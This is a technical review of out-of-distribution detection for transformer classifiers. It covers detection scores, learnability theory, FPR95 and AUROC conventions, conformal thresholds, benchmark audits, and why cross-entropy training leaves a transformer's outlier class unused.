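# Out-of-distribution detection for transformers: synthetic outliers, learnability guarantees and false-positive rates

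## The detection task and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Researchers study it mostly for classifiers. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Given a photograph of an apple, it still returns one of the ten, because it outputs ten probabilities that sum to one and none stands for "something else".

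A classifier can assign high probability to a wrong answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its predicted digits an average probability of 91%.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets two goals for a classifier trained only on in-distribution (ID) data. The classifier should assign each ID input to its correct class, and it should flag each outlier, an input from another distribution, as belonging to none of those classes. How the system handles a flagged input is a separate decision. It can abstain, for instance, or pass the input to a person.

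### Shifted inputs and unknown classes

A classifier can fail on unfamiliar data in two ways that people often confuse. Suppose its training photographs show dogs on grass, and a user submits a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate covariate shift, where the look of the inputs changes but the rule that links input to label stays the same. The correct label is still "dog", and a classifier that misses it has failed to generalise. In semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as when a user submits a photograph of a fox to a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier fails here if it does not detect that the fox belongs to neither class.

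A good system accepts the dog in the raincoat and rejects the fox. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, therefore counts a blurry dog as an ID input. It also includes a harder test that adds such shifted images to the ID side, and every current method struggled with it. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat ordinary mistakes, such as when the classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "dog", as a separate prediction problem.

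Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take near outliers from two other collections of object photographs, so the apple is a near outlier. Their far outliers are digits, textures and scenes, which differ from the training images in low-level statistics as well as in meaning. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used a clearer rule, in which near outliers show only semantic shift and far outliers also show an obvious covariate shift. Neither rule works well for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much that similarity in meaning does little to separate near outliers from far ones. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the ImageNet outlier sets by how difficult they were to detect, so detectors should be expected to do better on the far group.

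*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes a similar distinction for text, between semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, which do not. Film and book reviews illustrate background shift, since they share words of praise but differ in words such as "movie" and "book". A flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers faces semantic shift.

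A classifier may remain accurate under background shift. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its confidence was little use for telling the two sources apart, with an AUROC of 57.5%. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random outlier, so guessing gives 50%. A second model, which measured how predictable the wording was, reached 98.7%. For detecting news stories on unseen topics, the classifier's confidence did better than the second model (78.9% against 60.2%). It is debatable whether a detector should flag the Yelp reviews, since the classifier handles them correctly. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to the new domain may be the better response.

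### From tokens to logits

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments for text and small square patches for images. The network turns each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of identical blocks. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe each block as two steps in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*.

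The first step is attention, which moves information between tokens. The block computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that token's vector. A block usually has several such mechanisms, called heads, working in parallel. The second step is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

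After the last block, the network condenses the token vectors into a single one, the feature vector $z$. A final layer maps $z$ to one number per class, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, with $K = 10$ in the running example. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Zhou and colleagues allow two ways of rejecting an input. The model can have an additional output for an outlier class, $K+1$, and reject the input whenever that class has the largest logit. Alternatively, it can compare a detection score with a threshold.

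### Detection scores

A detection score is a single number for each input. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more ID-like input, and the detector rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so they reject inputs that score above it. A common threshold is the one that accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID inputs. All the scores described here are post-processors, which means they use a trained network and need no further training.

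The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

This score can work even though the digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, because the detector only needs scores to differ between ID inputs and outliers, and the classifier was usually even more confident on real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the score to separate digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

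Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, traced one weakness of the baseline to the softmax itself. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a two-class case, the logits (5, 1) and (12, 8) both give a top probability of 0.98, though the second pair is much larger. Liu and colleagues argue that this overall size carries evidence, because training tends to raise it for ID inputs. Their energy score keeps it:

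$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

For the two pairs of logits, the energy score gives 5.02 and 12.02. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six sets of outliers, at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the average share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 51% with the softmax score to 33% with the energy score. However, the energy score had a slightly lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on textures and house numbers.

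The third score ignores the logits and works on feature vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training features of each class $c$ as a cluster with centre $\mu_c$, and describe the spread of all the clusters by one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

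$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance by the cluster's spread in each direction. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 3 units from the centre is at distance 1 if it lies in the first direction and 6 if it lies in the second. The clusters share one matrix because a single class typically has too few examples to estimate its own matrix reliably, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes. On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers, Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC from 89.9% for the softmax baseline to 93.9%. The AUROC reached 99.1% when they also perturbed the inputs slightly and combined scores from several layers.

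*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines features with logits. It takes the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training features and rescales its length to match the typical largest logit. The rescaled length is added to the class logits as an extra logit, and the softmax probability of this extra logit is the score. A high score marks a likely outlier.

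Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that softmax-based and distance-based scores don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Softmax-based scores measure doubt about which known class fits, and distance-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two largely overlapped. As a result, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

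Li and colleagues tested whether a better formula could separate ID images from outliers using the features of ImageNet networks, two of them transformers. They trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ID images and outliers, which no real detector can do, and it still made many errors on the difficult outlier sets. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions changed from one outlier set to the next. They conclude that detecting outliers from these features is misspecified from the start. Their evidence is strong for near outliers, but the conclusion seems too harsh for far outliers, since simple scores often catch most of them.

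### PAC learning, and a boundary seen from one side

The dog experiment depends on what a model can learn from a training set about inputs the set doesn't contain. The usual framework for such questions is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

The loss measures how wrong one answer is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the whole distribution, including inputs that nobody has collected. The hypothesis space is the set of classifiers that the learning method can output. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, it contains every transformer of the kind described above, with any number of blocks and any width, together with a rule for rejecting inputs.

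A small example shows how a guarantee works. Suppose each input is a single number, with class A below some unknown cutoff and class B above it. The learning method sets its cutoff at the largest example of A in the training sample, so it errs only on inputs between that example and the true cutoff. The risk exceeds 5% only if every training example missed the 5% of the distribution just below the true cutoff. With $n$ independent examples, the chance of this is at most $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So for any distribution of the numbers, 59 examples are enough for a classifier that is approximately correct (at most 5% error) with high probability (at least 95%).

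Learning with a richer hypothesis space takes more examples. The standard measure of richness for two-class problems is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the space can label in every possible way. For example, take the classifiers that accept all numbers inside one interval and reject the rest. Given two points, there are intervals that accept both, neither, only the left one or only the right one, so all four labellings are possible. Given three points, no interval accepts the outer two and rejects the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. Under mild conditions, a hypothesis space is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

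All of this assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Outlier detection drops this assumption. Fang and colleagues study test data that mix ID inputs and outliers in unknown proportions. The training sample contains only ID inputs, so the classifier has to learn the boundary from examples on one side of it. Their definition of "learnable" otherwise keeps the PAC form. As the sample grows, the average gap between the risk of the learned classifier and the lowest risk in the hypothesis space must shrink to zero, at a rate that holds for every allowed distribution.

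A detector that accepts a single interval of inputs illustrates the problem. Suppose half of the ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, the other half lie between 2 and 3, and half of the test data are outliers. If the outliers all lie above 3, the interval from 0 to 3 makes no errors. If they all lie between 1 and 2, that interval accepts every outlier and has a risk of 0.5. The interval from 0 to 1 is then better, with a risk of 0.25, because it rejects every outlier and wrongly rejects only half of the ID inputs. The training data are the same in both cases, so more of them would not help in choosing between the intervals. Either choice exceeds the best interval's risk by 0.25 in one of the two cases. The same hypothesis space would be easy to learn if the sample included labelled outliers.

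Ordinary PAC guarantees hold for every distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that no guarantee this broad is possible for outlier detection. They also prove that any positive result must restrict which ID and outlier distributions can occur together, and must match that restriction to the hypothesis space.

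## Measuring false positives at 95% recall

A detector can make a mistake by accepting an outlier or by rejecting an ID input, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms, so an error rate means little without its threshold. Many papers therefore fix recall at 95% and report the false-positive rate at that point, called FPR95. Recall is the share of the positive class that the detector recognises.

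The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the detection score of every input in a test set of ID inputs and a test set of outliers.
2. Pick one of the two groups as the positive class, and find the threshold at which the detector recognises 95% of it.
3. Count the inputs in the other group that the detector mistakes for positives at this threshold, and divide by the size of that group.

### Two conventions

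Papers differ on whether ID inputs or outliers are the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses ID inputs, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The paper introduced ODIN, a post-processor that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs each image to widen the gap between the softmax scores of ID images and outliers. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% for the softmax baseline to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, as outliers.

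Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, define FPR95 the opposite way, as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The softmax baseline for CIFAR-10 averaged 34.9% in their tests. This is not directly comparable to the 34.7% from Liang and colleagues, which is the share of outliers missed.

The OpenOOD benchmark treats outliers as the positive class because, according to Zhang and colleagues, machine learning usually treats anomalies that way and Hendrycks and Gimpel did too. Li and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), among others, still treat in-distribution inputs as positive. The pytorch-ood library labels outliers 1 (positive) and in-distribution inputs 0 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the detectors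 library reverses these labels.

The same detector can have very different FPR95 values under the two conventions. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for outliers. A threshold of 1.36 accepts 95% of ID inputs, but 25% of outliers also score above it. Catching 95% of outliers requires a higher threshold of 3.29, because their scores are so spread out, and 61% of ID inputs fall below it. So this detector's FPR95 is either 25% or 61%. The two values would agree if both groups had normal scores with the same spread.

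### When outliers are rare

Consider an FPR95 of 14.46%, the figure for GROD, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose. Suppose a system with this FPR95 receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are outliers. The outcome depends on the convention behind the figure:

| | ID inputs positive | Outliers positive |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 855 | 950 |
| Outliers missed | 145 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | about 14,315 |
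| Share of flagged inputs that are outliers | 14.7% | 6.2% |

The last row is the precision of the flags. Under either convention, most flagged inputs are perfectly ordinary, because there are 99 ID inputs for every outlier. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers among the inputs, $r$ the share of outliers that the detector catches and $a$ the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

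With equal numbers of outliers and ID inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 94% or 87%.

A better detector doesn't always solve this. When ID inputs are the positive class, a detector with a perfect FPR95 of 0% catches all 1,000 outliers but still rejects 5% of ID inputs, which produces 4,950 false alarms and a precision of 17%. A user who expects few outliers needs a threshold that rejects fewer ID inputs, such as one that accepts 99.9% of them, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many outliers the detector would catch at that threshold. When outliers are the positive class, FPR95 would have to be below 1% for half of the flags to be correct.

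Some papers also report a detection error. Liang and colleagues define it as the plain average of the two error rates at 95% recall, which assumes that outliers are as common as ID inputs. An FPR95 of 14.46% gives a detection error of 9.7%. In the example with 1,000 outliers, the detector would misclassify 5.1% of inputs if ID is positive. A detector that accepted every input would misclassify only 1%, so the overall error rate is a poor measure of a detector when outliers are rare.

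### AUROC and the two AUPR measures

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. Fang and colleagues write it as an average over pairs of one ID input $x$ and one outlier $x'$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x) > s(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x) = s(x')\big)$$

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It stays the same if the positive class and the score's sign are both switched. It also doesn't depend on how common outliers are, which makes results easier to compare between test sets of different composition but means that precision can be very low even when AUROC is high.

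AUROC also covers thresholds that no user would choose. The detector with an FPR95 of 25% or 61%, depending on the convention, has an AUROC of 91%. A second detector, whose ID and outlier scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and whose means are 1.9 apart, has the same AUROC but an FPR95 of 40% under both conventions. The first detector is better for a user who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of ID inputs, and the second is better for a user who has to catch 95% of outliers.

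The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does take the share of outliers into account. Precision depends on which class is treated as positive, so there are two versions, which Liang and colleagues call AUPR-In (ID inputs positive) and AUPR-Out (outliers positive). A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set. If 1% of inputs are outliers, its AUPR-Out is about 1% but its AUPR-In is about 99%, so a high AUPR-In does not by itself show that a detector works.

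AUPR-Out is more informative than AUROC when outliers are rare, but it depends on the share of outliers in the test set, which may be very different from the share in use. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier for every five ID inputs, and their CIFAR-10 baseline had an AUROC of 89.3% and an AUPR of 59.2%. Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of outliers and ID inputs in their test on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, and measured an AUROC of 95.3% and an AUPR of 93.8% for the baseline. The AUPRs differ partly because the shares of outliers differ, so the gap doesn't reflect detection alone. Anyone who knows roughly how common outliers will be can instead use that share to calculate precision at the threshold they plan to use.

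### Sampling error

An FPR95 measured on a test set is an estimate with a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true value and $n$ is the number of independent inputs in the group where errors are counted. For $p = 14.46\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 12.3% to 16.6%. With 10,000 inputs, the interval narrows to about 0.7 points on either side.

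The threshold is an estimate too, since it comes from $m$ test inputs of the positive class. Including that source of error gives approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + s^2\,\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{m}}$$

where $s$ is the number of points by which the false-positive rate changes for each point of recall. In the example with an FPR95 of 25%, $s$ is about 1.5 when ID is positive. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.7 points. A gap of one or two points between methods on a test set of this size could easily be chance, although a comparison on the same inputs is somewhat more precise than two separate estimates suggest. Training the same network again from a different random start adds variation that the formula doesn't cover.

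### A threshold with a guarantee

Both conventions describe results on an existing test set. A user who deploys a detector usually has ID data but no sample of future outliers, and wants to know in advance how many false alarms to expect. Conformal inference, a set of statistical methods that don't assume a shape for the data distribution, makes this possible. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to outlier detection.

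The user sets aside $n$ ID inputs, the calibration set, which the network has not trained on. For a new input $x$, the p-value compares its score with the calibration scores:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few calibration inputs look as unusual as $x$. If the user flags every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$, the chance of falsely flagging a new ID input is at most $\alpha$.

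The proof is easiest to see with 19 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$. The p-value falls to $1/20 = 0.05$ only if the new input scores below all 19. If the new input is ID, it comes from the same source as the other 19, so each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. The argument works for any score, even one from a poor network, and for small calibration sets.

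The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so a particular set can give a higher rate. The true rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 points around 5% with 99 calibration inputs, and 0.7 points with 999. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the calibration set the user has drawn. Their upper bound on the false-alarm rate holds at all thresholds at once, so the user can look at the bound before choosing a threshold.

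They also prove that the basic p-values can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. This directly addresses the problem of rare outliers, but it can require many calibration inputs. Suppose the user wants to flag 1,000 of 100,000 inputs and keep the expected share of false alarms to 10%. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then requires p-values of 0.001 or less, which are possible only with at least 999 calibration inputs. With exactly 999, an outlier has to score below all of them to be flagged.

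None of these guarantees limits how many outliers a detector misses. The proof relies on a new ID input being interchangeable with the calibration inputs, which an outlier is not. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the guarantee at 5% but would catch only about 5% of outliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) note in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that controlling false alarms often comes with low power, meaning a low chance of catching an outlier.

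The guarantee also fails if the ID data change. If the calibration photographs are sharp and a camera later starts to produce blurry ones, the detector may reject far more than 5% of them. Reusing the calibration data in training breaks the guarantee as well. Karzanov and Detyniecki use one calibration set to guide training, so they keep a second one for the final test.

### What benchmark audits found

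An FPR95 also depends on whether the test outliers are really outliers. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that many contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. According to a summary in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), more than half of the images in some sets contained such objects. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

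ID images in the outlier set can greatly increase the measured FPR95. Suppose a detector accepts 14.46% of true outliers and 95% of ID images, and 10% of the outlier set is really ID. If those images score like other ID images, the measured FPR95 is $0.9 \times 14.46\% + 0.1 \times 95\%$, or 22.5%. If half of the outlier set is ID, it is 54.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set called NINCO, with 5,879 images that they checked by hand. They concluded that many detectors work better than earlier tests had suggested. However, many combinations of detector and classifier failed even on very simple test inputs, so a detector that works with one classifier may not work with another.

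OpenOOD includes NINCO among its near outliers for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because their content overlapped with the ID classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a later hand-checked set for ImageNet with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Overlap can also make results look too good. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 images from that set. A user who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't do this. Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on outliers from different classes than the test outliers. They also found that some methods in the first version of their benchmark had trained on outliers from the same classes as the test outliers, which turns detection into ordinary supervised classification.

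Balachandran describes the opposite mistake. A test on tobacco-industry documents used memos as the outliers, even though the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's ID reference data included them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, because it scored memos as more ID-like than the ID test documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and trained new models, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

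Balachandran developed a check for this mistake that needs no retraining. It flags a test set if a linear classifier trained with ID and outlier labels separates the two groups almost perfectly but the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65. In trials where the correct answer was known, the check found 18 of 20 faulty set-ups and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 sound ones. Among 24 pairs built from standard image datasets, it flagged only a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as outliers. Balachandran attributes this flag to the pair being hard to separate, since the narrow classes of CIFAR-100 cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows. The standard pairs therefore seem free of this mistake, though the check did not cover ImageNet-scale benchmarks.

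Even when a benchmark's labels are correct, FPR95 depends on which outliers it includes. For one CIFAR-100 network, Liang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 0.2% for ODIN on random noise and 49.5% on photographs of scenes. The average over all seven of their outlier sets is 24.8%. Removing the two sets of noise raises the same detector's average to 34.5%, a change much larger than the sampling error.

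The choice of near or far outliers therefore partly determines how good a detector looks. Long and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the two groups with a graded scale of semantic shift. Most detectors improved considerably as the shift grew, but some also flagged images whose style had changed a lot, regardless of their content. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that far outliers, such as textures shown to an object classifier, are unrealistic, and that tests should focus on unseen classes from the same domain, such as new animal breeds. This seems right for many uses, but a deployed system may also receive corrupted files or images from the wrong camera, so separate results for near and far outliers are more useful than one average.

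Pretraining complicates evaluation for transformers because most of them are first trained on a large general collection, which may include the classes that the benchmark treats as unknown. Zhang and colleagues require classifiers to train only on ID images, but they make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2, which have very large pretraining sets. Overlap can also arise with smaller models. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-outlier sets for ImageNet, takes its 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that many vision transformers use for pretraining, so these transformers may already have learned the names of the "unknown" classes.

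These images are still outliers for the 1,000-class task, and a detector should flag them. But the result may overestimate how well a detector handles objects that were also missing from the pretraining data. Any overestimate is hard to measure, because a clean test would require pretraining the network again without the test classes. Pretraining doesn't make the task trivial, though. Li and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on both ID and outlier features from the largest DINOv2 model still fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on ImageNet-OOD.

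### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors measure uncertainty or unusual features, not whether an input comes from another distribution. In their view, this problem goes beyond flawed benchmarks because it also applies to clean test sets. The full title of the conference version, *Position* by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), limits the claim to supervised classifiers, and the longer version extends it to most other approaches.

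Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Networks are less certain about these ID photographs, and softmax-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about outliers such as striped textures, on which the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%, with ID inputs as the positive class.

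The values for text were even higher. A transformer trained on MultiNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, two other sentence-pair datasets. Random scores would give 95%. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so a system that accepts its sentence pairs may be handling a covariate shift correctly. The failure on QNLI is more serious because QNLI poses a different task.

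Li and colleagues also consider several possible remedies. One is to measure the model's uncertainty about its parameters, for example by training multiple networks and checking where they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the ID training set grows, but a larger training set doesn't make outliers less likely to arrive. In one of their experiments, detection got worse with more ID data.

Another remedy is to model the density of the ID data and flag inputs with low density. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Simply treating smaller numbers as more ID-like gives 92%, the best possible result. The density is exactly right, but it treats an input of −2 as being as suspicious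 as an input of 2, when the outliers are nearly all on one side. By Bayes' rule, the quantity that matters is

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{outlier})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of all inputs. The numerator depends on what the outliers look like, and ID data don't contain that information.

Balachandran's measurements support the argument for near outliers but suggest a limit to it. Balachandran compared the AUROC of a linear classifier trained with outlier labels with that of the best detector trained without them. For near outliers, the gap was mostly between 0.02 and 0.10, though it reached 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers, it was 0.001. When outliers are far enough from the training data, a detector can identify them almost as well as the classifier trained with labels, even if it measures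 something other than whether an input is out of distribution. Balachandran also points out that the gap Li and colleagues describe remains even after a faulty benchmark is repaired, as the memo test was.

The comparison with a classifier trained on outliers also sets a very high standard. Such a classifier has information that no detector can get from ID data, so some of the gap would remain however well a detector was designed. Li and colleagues recommend instead estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this has the same difficulty because it requires either examples of outliers or an assumption about where they lie.

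## Why a transformer with enough capacity still accepts outliers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether transformers accept outliers because they are too small to represent the boundary around their training data. On artificial data simple enough to plot, transformers of almost every depth accepted the outliers, but the few exceptions suggest that size was not the obstacle.

### Three clusters in the plane

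Each input is a point with two coordinates. The two known classes follow normal distributions centred above and to the right of the origin, and the outliers follow a third centred below and to the left. Zhou and colleagues drew the exact centres and spreads at random and used about the same number of points from each cluster. To keep the clusters from overlapping, they removed points more than three standard deviations from their cluster's centre.

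This cut-off does not guarantee separation. If every random draw takes its average value, the centres of the first class and the outliers are 0.68 apart. Points can lie up to 0.54 from the first class's centre and 0.78 from the outliers' centre, so the two regions overlap. This overlap would explain some errors near the boundary, but not a general failure to recognise outliers.

The transformers have three outputs, one for each of the two known classes and one for the outlier class. Training used only examples of the known classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Most networks used very small blocks, with vectors of two numbers, two attention heads and four hidden units. Zhou and colleagues tried a wide range of depths because their capacity theorem guarantees that a deep enough network of this width can separate the data,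 but does not specify the depth.

Most of the networks classified the known classes accurately but assigned the outliers to one of those classes. Ignoring the outlier output and setting a threshold on the largest known-class probability didn't help, because the outliers' scores were similar to those of in-distribution points. Networks with 60 and 400 blocks did recognise the outliers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to chance.

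These two successes are strong evidence against a lack of capacity. Each block adds its result to the vector it receives, so a block whose output weights are all zero leaves the vector unchanged. A network with more than 60 blocks can therefore reproduce the 60-block solution by setting the output weights of its extra blocks to zero. If it still fails, training did not find that solution. This argument does not cover shallower networks, but the outliers lie to one side of the known classes, so even a nearly straight boundary would catch most of them.

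Zhou and colleagues describe the failure as severe overfitting, but an overfitted network does badly on new points from the known classes, and most of these networks did well on them. The experiment is weak evidence about attention because each input is a single token, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention step reduces to a linear transformation. Other classifiers that end in a softmax would probably fail in the same way.

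### What cross-entropy does to the outlier class

Suppose the network outputs the logits (2, 0, 0) for a training point from class A, in the order A, B, outlier. The softmax probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The three derivatives are −0.213, 0.107 and 0.107. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction, so this example raises the logit for A and lowers the other two. Examples from class B raise the logit for B again, but no example has the label "outlier". Every training point therefore pushes the outlier logit down.

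After training, a typical point from class A might have logits of (6, 0, −4) for A, B and the outlier class, which give the outlier class a probability below 0.01%. An outlier that resembles neither A nor B might have logits of (0, 0, −4). Because softmax probabilities must sum to 1, A and B get 49.5% each and the outlier class gets 0.9%. The network therefore accepts the outlier, even though it gives A and B equal probability.

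For the outlier class to win, its logit would have to be high in a region with no training data. The effect of training on such a region is easiest to calculate for the final layer, with the features held fixed. One training step on an ID input with feature vector $z$ changes the outlier logit at another feature vector $z'$ by

$$\Delta f_{K+1}(z') = -\eta \, p_{K+1}(z)\,(z \cdot z' + 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is negative unless $z$ and $z'$ point in clearly opposite directions, so the step usually lowers the outlier logit for outliers too. In a deep network the features also change during training, and the result far from the data depends partly on the random starting weights. This is probably how a few networks succeeded by luck.

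A threshold on the known-class probabilities can also fail because scaling up a feature vector can raise the highest probability. Suppose the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 2 at some feature vector, which gives A a probability of 88% in a two-class network. If the output layer has no constant terms, tripling the vector raises the difference to 6 and the probability to 99.8%. An outlier far beyond the class A cluster can therefore get a more ID-like score than most of the cluster.

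Zhou and colleagues also considered adding a penalty for classifying ID inputs as outliers. On its own, the penalty has almost no effect, because a network that classifies its ID training data correctly already gives those inputs a near-zero probability of being outliers.

### What pretraining added in 2020 and 2021

The networks in the toy experiment started from random weights, but a pretrained transformer's features may separate outliers from ID inputs before the classifier is trained on any labels. Several early studies found that pretrained transformers detected outliers much better than previous networks. The models they tested are now old, but their comparisons help show where the advantage came from.

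In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, then used the softmax score to detect five kinds of outliers, including newsgroup posts and image captions. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) raised false alarms on an average of 92.2% of in-distribution sentences, barely better than random scores. The average rate was 63.1% for the best network that was not a transformer and 30.5% for BERT Large, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words.

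The amount of pretraining data does not explain this gap. Some of the older networks used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pretraining set had about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied data and the fill-in-the-word task may each account for part of the gain. RoBERTa, a similar transformer with a larger and more varied pretraining set, had a higher false-alarm rate (43.0%) than BERT Large, although its AUROC was almost the same.

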